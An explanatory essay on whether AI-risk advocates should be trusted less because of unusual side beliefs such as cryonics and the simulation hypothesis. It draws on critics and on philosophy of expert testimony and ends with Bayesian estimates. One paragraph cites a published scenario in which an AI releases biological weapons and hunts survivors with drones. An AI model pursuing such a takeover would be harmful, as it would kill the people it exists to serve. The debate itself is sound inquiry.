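# Judging AI-risk advocates by their other unusual beliefs

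## What is the inference, and who has drawn it about AI risk?

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence may kill humanity or permanently disempower it. For years its strongest advocates were a fairly small circle of writers, programmers and philosophers, some of whom hold other views that outsiders find strange. Some have paid a company to freeze them after death, and some think we may well live in a computer simulation. Critics often treat such views as a reason to discount the warnings about AI.

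A side belief is a view someone holds on a matter other than the one in dispute. The critics' inference has four steps:

1. This person holds belief B.
2. B is odd.
3. People who hold odd beliefs judge badly.
4. So this person's word on AI counts for little.

Suppose a computer scientist who has paid to be frozen after death says in an interview that AI could kill everyone. A viewer has no way to check the technical case, but she can form an opinion of the freezing, and she thinks he has spent his money on a fantasy. So she trusts him less about AI. Much of the appeal of this inference is that it saves her a lot of reading.

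"Odd" in step 2 can mean that few people hold B or that the evidence is against B, and the scientist has made a mistake only in the second sense. Step 3 is an empirical generalisation about people, and it has to hold across both the subject of B and AI. Step 4 is about how far to trust someone's word. It leaves open whether AI is dangerous, since people with poor judgment are sometimes right, and whether the scientist's published arguments are good. B also has to be something other than the fear of AI. If the viewer objects only to the scientist's belief that machines will kill everyone, she has assumed what she set out to decide.

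### The communities and the beliefs

Critics who draw this inference point to two overlapping communities. One is the rationalists, who grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes them as setting out to improve individual reasoning with mathematical tools such as Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a superhuman AI himself, but he later decided that nobody knew how to make one safe. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

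Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. Its members began with measures such as mosquito nets, which might save more lives than showier and costlier projects. Some of its philosophers then argued that future people matter as much as living ones, a position called longtermism. On that view, anything that could cause human extinction is extremely important, so AI became a higher priority for the movement.

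Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Its customers bet that the cold preserves whatever makes them who they are, and that future technology can repair the rest. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation. The usual argument for it is that if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants, simulated minds will far outnumber the others, so any given mind is probably simulated. Neither belief is about the dangers of AI, and a person can hold one without the other.

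### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

In October 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb that contains most of the points later critics have made. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He was replying to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also called *Superintelligence*, about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human beings.

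Cegłowski argued that many believers in superintelligence are extremely clever and can out-argue almost anybody, so a listener who loses an argument to them learns little about who is right. He took the point from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and prominent rationalist. As a young man, Alexander used to read alternative histories by crackpots and find each one convincing, then read the rebuttal and find that convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own sense of conviction.

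Cegłowski offered a parable for people in this position. Visitors in funny robes knock at the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. A householder who takes the inside view questions them about the UFO, weighs their answers, and after an hour may be completely convinced. On the outside view, the householder notices that the visitors wear robes and beads, live in a remote compound, and have a creepy habit of speaking in unison, and concludes from experience that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound.

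The parable is good, but it fits the four steps less well than it first appears to. Robes and unison speech are matters of dress and conduct, not belief. The visitors have no side beliefs in the story, since the UFO is what they came to talk about. The parable gives a reason to be wary of strange groups, but a listener who wants to discount somebody for believing in cryonics has to add that step themselves.

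Cegłowski turned to the side beliefs later in the talk, under the heading "Transhuman Voodoo". (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death.) He said that anyone persuaded by AI risk has "to adopt an entire basket of deplorable beliefs that go with it". He listed tiny machines that end material scarcity, the copying of minds into new bodies or virtual worlds, the resurrection of the dead, and the colonisation of the galaxy. He treated simulation separately and more cautiously, saying that people who think conscious artificial life is possible, and that AI could design vastly more powerful computers, are "likely to believe" that we live in a simulation. He mentioned cryonics only as "frozen heads", in a list of four ways that superintelligence might make people immortal.

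In the four steps, a critic starts from someone's odd belief and ends by doubting the person. Cegłowski's basket argument runs in the opposite direction. He started from AI risk and claimed that it commits people to the odd beliefs. If it does, and those beliefs are false, then AI risk is false too, regardless of anyone's judgment. The argument therefore depends on whether AI risk does commit people to the other beliefs. A person can fear a machine that kills people with an ordinary virus and have no opinion about the galaxy.

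He came closest to step 3 when he compared AI risk to string theory. In his view, people who reach preposterous conclusions by a long chain of abstract reasoning, and feel sure of them, are "the wrong people to be running a culture". This at least supplies a mechanism, because if too much faith in long chains of reasoning produces both the belief in uploading and the fear of AI, a listener can learn something about the second from the first. His conclusion, though, was about who should have power and influence, not whose testimony to believe.

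Besides taking the outside view, Cegłowski spent a long stretch of the talk on the merits of the argument for superintelligence. He objected that nobody can define intelligence well enough to say that it can be maximised, that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that the AI of 2016 had advanced by taking in data rather than by redesigning itself. To listeners who still found the case persuasive, he offered the cult-like atmosphere as a reason to hesitate.

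### Becker's true believers

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, made the charge in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Farrell, he begins with Yudkowsky's hopes that everyone will have perfect health, immortality, and a mansion with robot servants. Becker groups these hopes with the Singularity (the point at which AI improves itself so fast that human life changes beyond recognition), space settlement and mind uploading, and calls them all together an "ideology of technological salvation".

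Becker argues for step 2 more carefully than most critics do, because he tries to show that the beliefs are unfounded and not just unpopular. In an extract on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*, he cites Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, who calls current commercial cryonics "garbage". Against endless growth, he told Justin Hendrix in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025) that energy use has been rising by about 3% a year. At that rate people would need all the energy on Earth within a couple of centuries, the whole output of the sun a thousand years later, and everything in the observable universe a few thousand years after that. Growth therefore has to stop, which Becker says many of these futurists fail to see. If he is right, they have made an error that a physics student could catch, which is better evidence of poor judgment than an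 unusual hobby would be.

In the same interview, Becker called the outlook of the technology billionaires "almost a religious faith" and said it conveniently matches their business interests. He is kinder, in a way, about the writers. He told Benjamin Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that Yudkowsky is "very clearly a true believer" who argues in good faith. He considers Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the Singularity, deluded but not a liar.

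*The Atlantic* published Becker's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", as his friend Dave Karpf notes in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. A useful idiot is someone who sincerely serves a cause without seeing whose cause it is. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Becker wrote that those who predict destruction and those who predict paradise serve the same interests, and that the book feeds a "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". The title thus implies both that Yudkowsky and Soares judge badly and that somebody else profits.

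One of Becker's remarks is in tension with step 3, which requires bad judgment to carry over from one subject to another. The investor Peter Thiel once suggested moving string theorists into research on AI or longevity. Becker told Riley that this was naive, because talent in one field gives no reason to expect talent in another. Bad judgment may carry over more readily than talent, but that would need evidence.

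Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for this collection of beliefs. A net.wars review of Becker's book (2025) spells it out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalists, altruism and longtermism. The reviewer encountered much of this in a 1992 assignment on a book about cryonicists, desert rocket-builders and people hoping to back up their brains, and finds today's dreams unchanged. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres blames "dangerous ideologies" for the present effort to build a digital god. In this form, the accusation is mainly against the people building AI. Someone who wants them to stop may come from the same milieu and still agree with Torres on that question.

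*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) is probably the clearest example of step 4. Watkins says that Yudkowsky is not a serious person and that treating him as one harms everybody. Part of the evidence is Yudkowsky's view that a digital copy of your brain would be you, and you could live on in it. But Watkins doesn't extend this judgment to the claim about AI risk, and admits to having no idea whether AI will one day kill us all.

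### Duncan and the Coxon resignation

In September 2026, the question of who was giving the warnings became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the early training that makes large models capable, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote in a farewell note that the people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030 or so, and that he was not repeating a marketing line. He gave up equity that would have vested two months later. The note had more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done.

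In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), published eight days after the resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan argues that nobody can realistically weigh the warning about AI without understanding the people who give it. He writes that the loudest of them come from a single internet subculture, about twenty-five years old, whose members believe they think more clearly than everyone else. Its alumni now work in the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that pay for the research.

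He then describes a winter ceremony in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people came, including employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it. There were readings and a choir of twenty-eight. The chandeliers were dimmed one by one, and when the room was darkest the organiser said he did not think humanity would make it. Duncan remarks that the evening provided everything a religion provides. Cegłowski had taken the same outside view ten years earlier.

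Duncan's thesis has some merit. If many of the people sounding the alarm learned their fears from the same few blogs, then ten of them agreeing is weaker evidence than ten strangers agreeing. But Duncan mostly supplies facts about a social scene, and step 1 needs a fact about a person. He introduces Coxon by his job, his note and the money he gave up, then turns to the subculture. Applying the four steps to Coxon requires knowing what Coxon thinks about, say, cryonics or simulations. Membership of a community where such views are common is a substitute for that knowledge, and a worse one the more the members' views differ.

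Sometimes people are put off by how advocates behave rather than by what they believe. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls that the audience at a book talk laughed when he asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other. He declines to judge the predictions and accepts that the researchers mean what they say, but their calm seems weird to him. They put the chance of disaster in the near future at 10 or 20% and then write long, carefully qualified posts about it, when most people would be distraught.

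### Three other charges

Critics who draw the inference from advocates' other unusual beliefs often make other complaints too, and answering one may not answer the rest.

One claim is that the advocates profit from the fear. In *The AI Con*, quoted by Religion News Service, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna grant that some signatories of public warnings are sincerely worried, but say that others advertise AI's danger in order to advertise its power and attract investment or research money. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. After Coxon's resignation, Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. These claims concern the advocates' motives, which are separate from their judgment. A cynic selling fear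 may have excellent judgment, while Becker portrays Kurzweil as having terrible judgment but no wish to deceive. Coxon gave up his equity, which is decent evidence that he was not in it for the money, but it isn't evidence about his judgment, since people also give up fortunes for bad ideas.

Some critics also complain that members of the community have behaved badly. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, connects Yudkowsky's writing with readers of his who were later accused of serious wrongdoing. Duncan lists a work of fan fiction, a set of political ideas and allegations of mistreatment together. Misconduct can be a reason to trust someone less, especially if it involves dishonesty about evidence. But one member's misconduct is very little evidence of how well another member understands machine learning.

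The last complaint is that the claim about AI is absurd in itself. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport answered the Anthropic employees by stating flatly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create a superintelligent AI. One has to look at the technology to find out whether he is right, and opinions about cryonics are irrelevant. Some reviewers who reject the advocates' side beliefs judge the AI claim separately. A reviewer in Arc strongly disagrees with the transhumanism of Yudkowsky and Soares, but finds it hard to say whether they are right about AI and thinks it unwise to dismiss them. The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

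People can disagree about whether a critic is attacking a claim or the people who make it. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by some social-media posts, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). According to Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander answered the arguments but still called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

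Pinker's next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting a forecast from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one version of the scenario, an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker adds that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, which the scenario's authors had called the most likely year, was by then about six weeks away, though their median dates were somewhat later. Dates and probabilities like these can be checked against events or other people's estimates, and the result doesn't depend on whether the scenario's authors have cryonics contracts.

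## Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by the claimant's other beliefs?

Logic textbooks list the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks a speaker instead of what the speaker said, as a fallacy. Suppose an engineer who believes in ghosts argues that a bridge will fall because its bolts have rusted through. The engineer's belief in ghosts has no bearing on whether the bolts have rusted. Other people can in principle check an argument's premises, and whether the conclusion follows from them doesn't depend on who is speaking. So a reader who goes through the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and rejects it because of Yudkowsky's views on digital copies of brains has made a mistake. The case may still be bad, but those views don't show what is wrong with it.

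A lot of what people hear about AI risk is testimony rather than argument, though. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone. Anyone who becomes more worried on hearing his estimate is relying on his judgment, so his credibility matters a good deal.

Alvin Goldman gives an example in *Experts* (2001). You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have no reason to doubt him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. It is then reasonable to stop believing him, even though you have found no error in anything he said.

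You would go wrong if you concluded that the car he called red must be some other colour. Once you discard his testimony, you are back where you were before he spoke. In the same way, a listener who decides that an AI-risk advocate has hopeless judgment should go back to whatever she would have thought about AI if he had kept quiet. She has no new reason to think AI safe. (She would have one only if he were wrong more often than someone guessing, which takes some doing.)

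It can be fair to judge testimony by its source. It is less clear that believing in cryonics makes someone unreliable on AI risk the way a blindfold would make an eyewitness unreliable.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman's main subject is a harder case. A novice, in his sense, can't check the technical claims in dispute, and two apparent experts are telling her opposite things. Scientists can size each other up by using their own opinions about the subject. The novice has no such opinions, or doesn't trust them enough, so she needs evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman considers five kinds:

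1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including the degrees and other credentials they have earned;
4. interests and biases that might distort their views;
5. their track records.

A novice can learn less from experts' arguments than one might expect, because much of any expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which she can't verify from her own knowledge. She can still watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes that as some sign that the first knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this sign is nearly worthless, because a well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who can't debate. Cegłowski made the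 same complaint about believers in superintelligence.

Counting heads has a problem that Goldman works out in probabilities. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe some hypothesis H, and the novice already knows what X thinks. Y's agreement gives her extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes has a probability of 1 of agreeing with him, whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he does so just as often when it is false as when it is true.

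Duncan's complaint about a single subculture amounts to a claim that these two probabilities are close together. They would be further apart for a researcher who heard Yudkowsky's reasons, thought of objections Yudkowsky had missed, and accepted the conclusion only after answering them. Goldman counts such a person as partly independent, even though the idea came from someone else.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But he thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge now can sometimes be checked by anyone later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day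 will be able to see whether it happens. If the same astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can tell that he knows something she doesn't, without learning any astronomy.

Side beliefs aren't among Goldman's five kinds of evidence, though he doesn't present the list as complete. They are closest to a track record, since a person who signs up for cryonics has in effect made a forecast. But the outcome of that forecast isn't known yet, and it is hard to say when, if ever, the simulation hypothesis could be checked. A critic who counts either belief as a failure is therefore judging it by her own opinions. Scientists routinely judge one another this way, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls calibration, and the method is about as reliable as the judge's own knowledge of the subject.

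### Anderson's crackpots

Elizabeth Anderson includes a person's other beliefs among her criteria for judging whether to trust them. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that people with a high-school education and web access can work out whom to trust on questions such as climate change. She asks them to assess three things about anyone who makes a scientific claim.

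Anderson thinks people judging scientific testimony should first look at expertise. She ranks laypeople at the bottom, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then active researchers in the relevant field, and finally that field's leaders. The weight of their testimony rises steeply near the top. People should then consider honesty, which she thinks they should doubt if a scientist has a conflict of interest, has faked or cherry-picked data, or keeps misrepresenting opponents.

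She calls the last quality epistemic responsibility, by which she means answering to other inquirers when they ask for reasons or raise objections. She gives four signs that someone lacks it:

- evading peer review, for example by refusing to share data or by going to the press before the experts;
- repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation;
- "advancing crackpot theories in domains other than the one under investigation", such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS;
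- choosing to associate with crackpots, for example by publishing their work or publishing in their venues.

A layperson can spot some of this without knowing the science. Anderson imagines a man who says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the man just repeats his claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered.

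Anderson treats belief in a crackpot theory, such as the denial that HIV causes AIDS, as a sign that a person ignores what others have shown, rather than as a sign of low expertise or low intelligence. On that account, a belief should count for less against someone who answers objections to it. A cryonics customer who has read neurobiologists' case against the practice and explains where he disagrees may well be wrong, but he hasn't ignored the objections.

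Anderson also limits the criterion severely. Scientists can recognise homeopathy as a crackpot theory, but she doesn't expect laypeople to. So laypeople should count only theories that the public generally knows to be unfounded, and the same limit applies when they judge who is a crackpot by association.

The simulation hypothesis plainly falls outside that limit. Its defenders rely on a philosophical argument and are not ignoring a well-known refutation. Finding the idea ridiculous, as many people do, is not the same as knowing it to be baseless.

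Cryonics is less clear-cut. Specialists can assess how much present methods preserve, and Becker's neurobiologist was scathing. But nobody can know much about what future technology will be able to repair. Some customers may also pay for cryonics while thinking it probably won't work. Researchers have tested homeopathy in clinical trials for decades, so if even homeopathy doesn't meet Anderson's standard, cryonics probably doesn't either.

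Anderson can also be read more loosely. Elsewhere in the paper, she gives laypeople credit for anything they could find in the first few results of a simple Google search, or by following prominent links from there. A search for cryonics can turn up scientists who dismiss it, so by that standard belief in it might count against an advocate. But then belief in homeopathy would count too, and Anderson uses that as her example of what to leave out.

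If cryonics isn't a crackpot theory in Anderson's restricted sense, its admirers aren't crackpots in that sense, and the criterion about association doesn't count against people who publish alongside them. Otherwise the criterion would apply to many people, including AI researchers who post on LessWrong, where cryonics has long had admirers. Duncan suspects the whole subculture for much the same reason.

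Anderson also tells laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus. AI researchers disagree sharply about whether AI might kill everyone. On Anderson's advice, then, the viewer who watched a computer scientist with a cryonics contract warn about AI shouldn't have taken his word anyway, so his contract makes little difference. She shouldn't take Cal Newport's flat denial on trust either.

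### Novices who start from the wrong place

The philosopher Johnny Brennan argues that Anderson's criteria are hardest to use for the people who need them most, novices who already hold the wrong opinions. A man who thinks HIV doesn't cause AIDS will think a virologist is advancing a crackpot theory. He follows the criteria and gets the wrong result, and the criteria give him no way to notice the mistake. Brennan's remedy is for novices to examine themselves the way they examine experts. He was never very optimistic about this, and in a later exchange on the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective he agreed with his critics that he should be even less so.

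Levy is even more pessimistic. He thinks that people on every side of a dispute already use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, but only to extend the trust they start with. Someone who trusts mainstream climate science respects credentials from mainstream institutions, while a sceptic respects the people whom other sceptics respect. Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan regards Happer as an outsider to climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy replies that the problem is worse than Brennan thinks, because climate science draws on physics, so even identifying an outsider takes some expertise.

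Levy's objection is weaker when nearly everyone rejects the side belief. Most people know that HIV causes AIDS, so they can reasonably put less trust in someone who denies it. The objection applies fully when the side belief is itself part of the dispute. Critics of AI-risk advocates tend to think cryonics is absurd, while some of the advocates think it is sensible, so a novice has to decide whom to trust about cryonics before she can use it to decide whom to trust about AI.

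Even a real crackpot theory has to be used with care as evidence against someone's other claims. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he came to deny that a virus causes AIDS. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later paper with the same short title as Goldman's, uses his case to show that prizes and posts reflect a scientist's past ability, which the scientist may since have lost. One can also conclude from the case that Duesberg's later views are no reason to throw out his earlier virology.

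### Ann and Beth

Anderson relies on what the public knows. But a critic might have thought about cryonics and simulations for herself and be confident that the advocates are wrong about both. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) offers probably the best philosophical defence of trusting them less about AI risk for that reason.

Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of it. When Ann considers how likely Beth is to be right about abortion, she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion but still takes into account Beth's answers to these related questions.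 She concludes that Beth is less likely than she is to be right about abortion, however clever and honest Beth may be.

This is very close to what critics of AI-risk advocates do, and Elga thinks Ann is reasonable. He says you should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely you thought she was to be right if the two of you disagreed, leaving aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. If you would have expected to be right half the time, she is your epistemic peer on that question, and you should give her conclusion the same weight as your own.

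The rule allows some discounting, but it forbids treating a disagreement as evidence that the other person is the worse judge. Elga asks you to imagine that you and a friend are judging horse races, and that you think she is as good at it as you are. You see horse A win and she sees horse B win. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right. You could then be just as sure each time you disagreed about a later race. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy of them and would be all but certain that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you the result of a single race. You would only have compared your opinions with hers and assumed that yours were more likely to be right when they differed. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Elga thinks it is absurd even if you really are the better judge.

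A critic therefore can't treat her disagreement with an advocate about AI as evidence that he has poor judgment, and then discount his claims about AI on that basis. She needs a separate reason to think he judges badly, which his other unusual beliefs are supposed to provide.

Elga allows a person to favor her own answer when a friend's answer seems insane. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can be fairly confident that the second has made a mistake. Before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right in any case where her friend's answer looked that crazy. This does not hold if the friend finds her answer just as crazy and each of them has been wrong in about half of such disagreements. Many AI-risk advocates are baffled that other people are calm, and those people find the advocates equally baffling.

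### Is Ann entitled to her own opinions?

Elga considers an obvious objection to Ann's reasoning. Ann marks Beth down for being wrong about souls and rights, but Beth is wrong about them only if Ann is right, and Beth disputes that too. The objector says that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one big disagreement, set aside all her views about it, and then assess Beth.

The complaint draws on David Christensen's principle, which Elga adopts, that people must assess explanations of a disagreement independently of the disputed issue. You may say that your friend got a sum wrong because she was drunk, but you may not infer that she was drunk because she got it wrong. A critic who cites an advocate's views on cryonics meets this requirement if the two disagree only about AI risk. Usually they disagree about cryonics too, and then it is much less clear that the critic meets it.

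Elga answers that Ann can't do what the objector asks. You can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored what you had read in the tabloids, because that information is fairly separate from your other beliefs, but you can't say what you would think of her if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists. Ann's views on the cluster make up a large part of her moral and political outlook, and once she sets them aside there is no fact about what she would think of Beth's moral judgment. She may know that Beth is excellent at mathematics and film criticism, but whether she thinks those talents predict good judgment in ethics would also depend on her ethical views. So the rule doesn't yield an answer about the wider disagreement, and Ann isn't obliged to suspend judgment.

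This works for Ann because she and Beth disagree about so much. Elga says that if they shared most of their political outlook and differed only over abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one. Most critics of AI-risk advocates seem to be in a position like this second one. A sceptical computer scientist and a worried one agree about arithmetic, programming, most of physics, and what counts as a well-run experiment. The sceptic can set aside cryonics and simulations and still have plenty of evidence to judge the worried scientist by, including published work and any forecasts that can now be checked. Since the sceptic can meet Christensen's requirement, it is hard to see why she should be excused from it.

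Another problem is that anybody can reason as Ann does. Beth can discount Ann for being wrong about souls. An advocate who has signed up for cryonics may think the case for it is easy, because it costs a modest sum and offers some chance of a much longer life, while the alternative offers none. To him, a critic who laughs at the idea without estimating that chance has shown that she judges ideas by whether they sound normal. By Elga's rule, he may then discount her when she says that AI is nothing to worry about. Elga even allows that if your friend has been wrong often enough on allied issues, you should become *more* confident when you learn that she disagrees with you. The critic and the advocate could therefore both become more confident after learning that they disagree.

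One could avoid the symmetry by holding, as Thomas Kelly does, that it matters who has actually assessed the evidence correctly. On that view, if the critic has judged the evidence for cryonics well, she may rely on her opinion of it and the advocate may not rely on his. This may be true, but it isn't much use to either of them, since each already believes they are the one who judged well, and it is even less use to a bystander with no opinion about cryonics.

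Ann's move also depends on the questions being allied. What someone thinks about souls plainly affects what they think about abortion. It is far from obvious that views on cryonics and machine learning are connected in the same way. If they aren't, even a justified low opinion of cryonics gives the critic little reason to doubt what a believer in it says about AI.

### Does argument screen off authority?

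AI-risk advocates often reply that nobody has to take their word for anything, because they have published their reasons. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is that argument screens off authority. One piece of evidence screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. A forecast of rain is some evidence that it rained last night, but once you have looked in the rain gauge you can forget the forecast. If a full assessment of an argument screens off the facts about its author, then

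P(H, given the argument and the author) = P(H, given the argument).

Matthew Graves applied the idea to Cegłowski's talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Graves accepts that signs of crankishness are evidence and that people should consider them before hearing the reasons for a claim. But suppose two people look like cranks, and one predicts that UFOs will land in Greenland within a century while the other predicts human-level AI in the same period. If only the AI predictor has good arguments, Graves sees little point in continuing to worry about how either looked.

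Graves explains what is wrong with ad hominem reasoning by imagining one clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. You can object to either claim because a clown made it, but only the second implies that 0 = 1. The objection that a claim implies 0 = 1 is useful because it works better against false claims than against true ones. For the same reason, Graves distrusts objections that would have worked equally well against people who turned out to be right. Before Norman Borlaug bred the wheat that prevented mass famine, if someone had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone could have replied that almost nobody does that.

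The clown example is a little too easy, because anyone who can add can check the sum and ignore who said it. If clowns got most of their sums wrong, a listener who couldn't add would do well to consider that the speaker was a clown.

Graves also provides a small piece of evidence against judging by association. He finds the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable", since our universe doesn't look like something a computer could easily run. A critic who assumed he believed it because he wrote on behalf of one of the organisations most worried about AI would have been wrong.

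For a novice, though, the screening is only partial. According to Goldman, she usually doesn't know all of the expert's premises, can't judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know the facts that would undermine the argument. Grundmann adds that what laypeople find convincing doesn't correlate with what is true, because many true theories strike them as absurd. A novice who reads a book on AI risk and thinks it makes sense has assessed only the part of the argument she can see, and is still taking the author's word for the rest.

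Grundmann reverses Yudkowsky's slogan, so that authority screens off argument. He thinks a layperson who recognises someone as an expert should stop relying on her own reasons about the matter, because the expert has more evidence and reasons better from it. To find the best expert opinion, he tells her to look for broad agreement among scientists, and he considers every other sign of expertise to be of marginal value. But she won't find that agreement on AI risk, so she has no settled authority to replace the arguments she can't fully assess.

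An advocate's other beliefs can, in principle, tell something to a novice who can't evaluate his arguments about AI herself. If he overlooked strong objections to cryonics, he may also have overlooked strong objections to his views on AI, and she wouldn't notice. But she has better ways to find out. Scott Alexander stopped believing crackpot histories because he read rebuttals of them. A novice will learn more about what AI-risk advocates omit by reading one good critic than by asking whether they have signed up for cryonics. She can also check whether they answer that critic or just repeat themselves, which Anderson thinks she can do without understanding the technical details.

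The premises are harder for the novice to judge, since she can't check them however many critics she reads. But the argument is in print, so someone else can check them, preferably someone who isn't a disciple of the author. If a machine-learning researcher who thinks cryonics is garbage goes through the premises, raises her own objections and still accepts the conclusion, the novice can rely on that researcher's word for the technical parts. She then has very little reason to care that the original author plans to have his body cryonically preserved.

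## How far should an odd belief lower trust?

A novice who can't check an advocate's premises, and can't find anyone else who has checked them, has to decide how much to trust him. If his other beliefs should lower her trust, a little arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much and helps show what that depends on.

Take again the viewer who hears a computer scientist with a cryonics contract warn that AI could kill everyone. Suppose she sorts speakers into careful people, who test an idea before they accept it, and credulous people, who accept it because it excites them. Before she takes the contract into account, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the scientist is careful and a 20% chance that he is credulous. She also assumes that 5% of careful people and 40% of credulous people would sign up for cryonics.

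These numbers are illustrative, and nobody is purely one type or the other. The numbers are fairly favorable to the critics, though, because they imply that signing a cryonics contract is strong evidence of credulity.

### One odd belief or three

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such speakers, 800 are careful and 200 are credulous. If 40 of the careful speakers and 80 of the credulous ones have signed up for cryonics, then 80 of the 120 who signed up, or two in three, are credulous.

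A quicker way to get there uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is 0.4 divided by 0.05, or 8. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that the scientist is credulous start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The contract is strong evidence, but there is still one chance in three that he is careful, because careful people were four times as common to begin with.

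Now suppose he also believes in dowsing and thinks that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays, and that each of these beliefs is as rare among careful people and as common among credulous people as cryonics is. The viewer can multiply by 8 for each belief if the beliefs are independent within each group, so that careful people with cryonics contracts are no more likely than other careful people to believe in dowsing, and likewise for credulous people. The combined ratio is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the chance that he is credulous rises to about 99%. Among the thousand speakers, about 13 credulous people would hold all three beliefs, and probably no careful person would.

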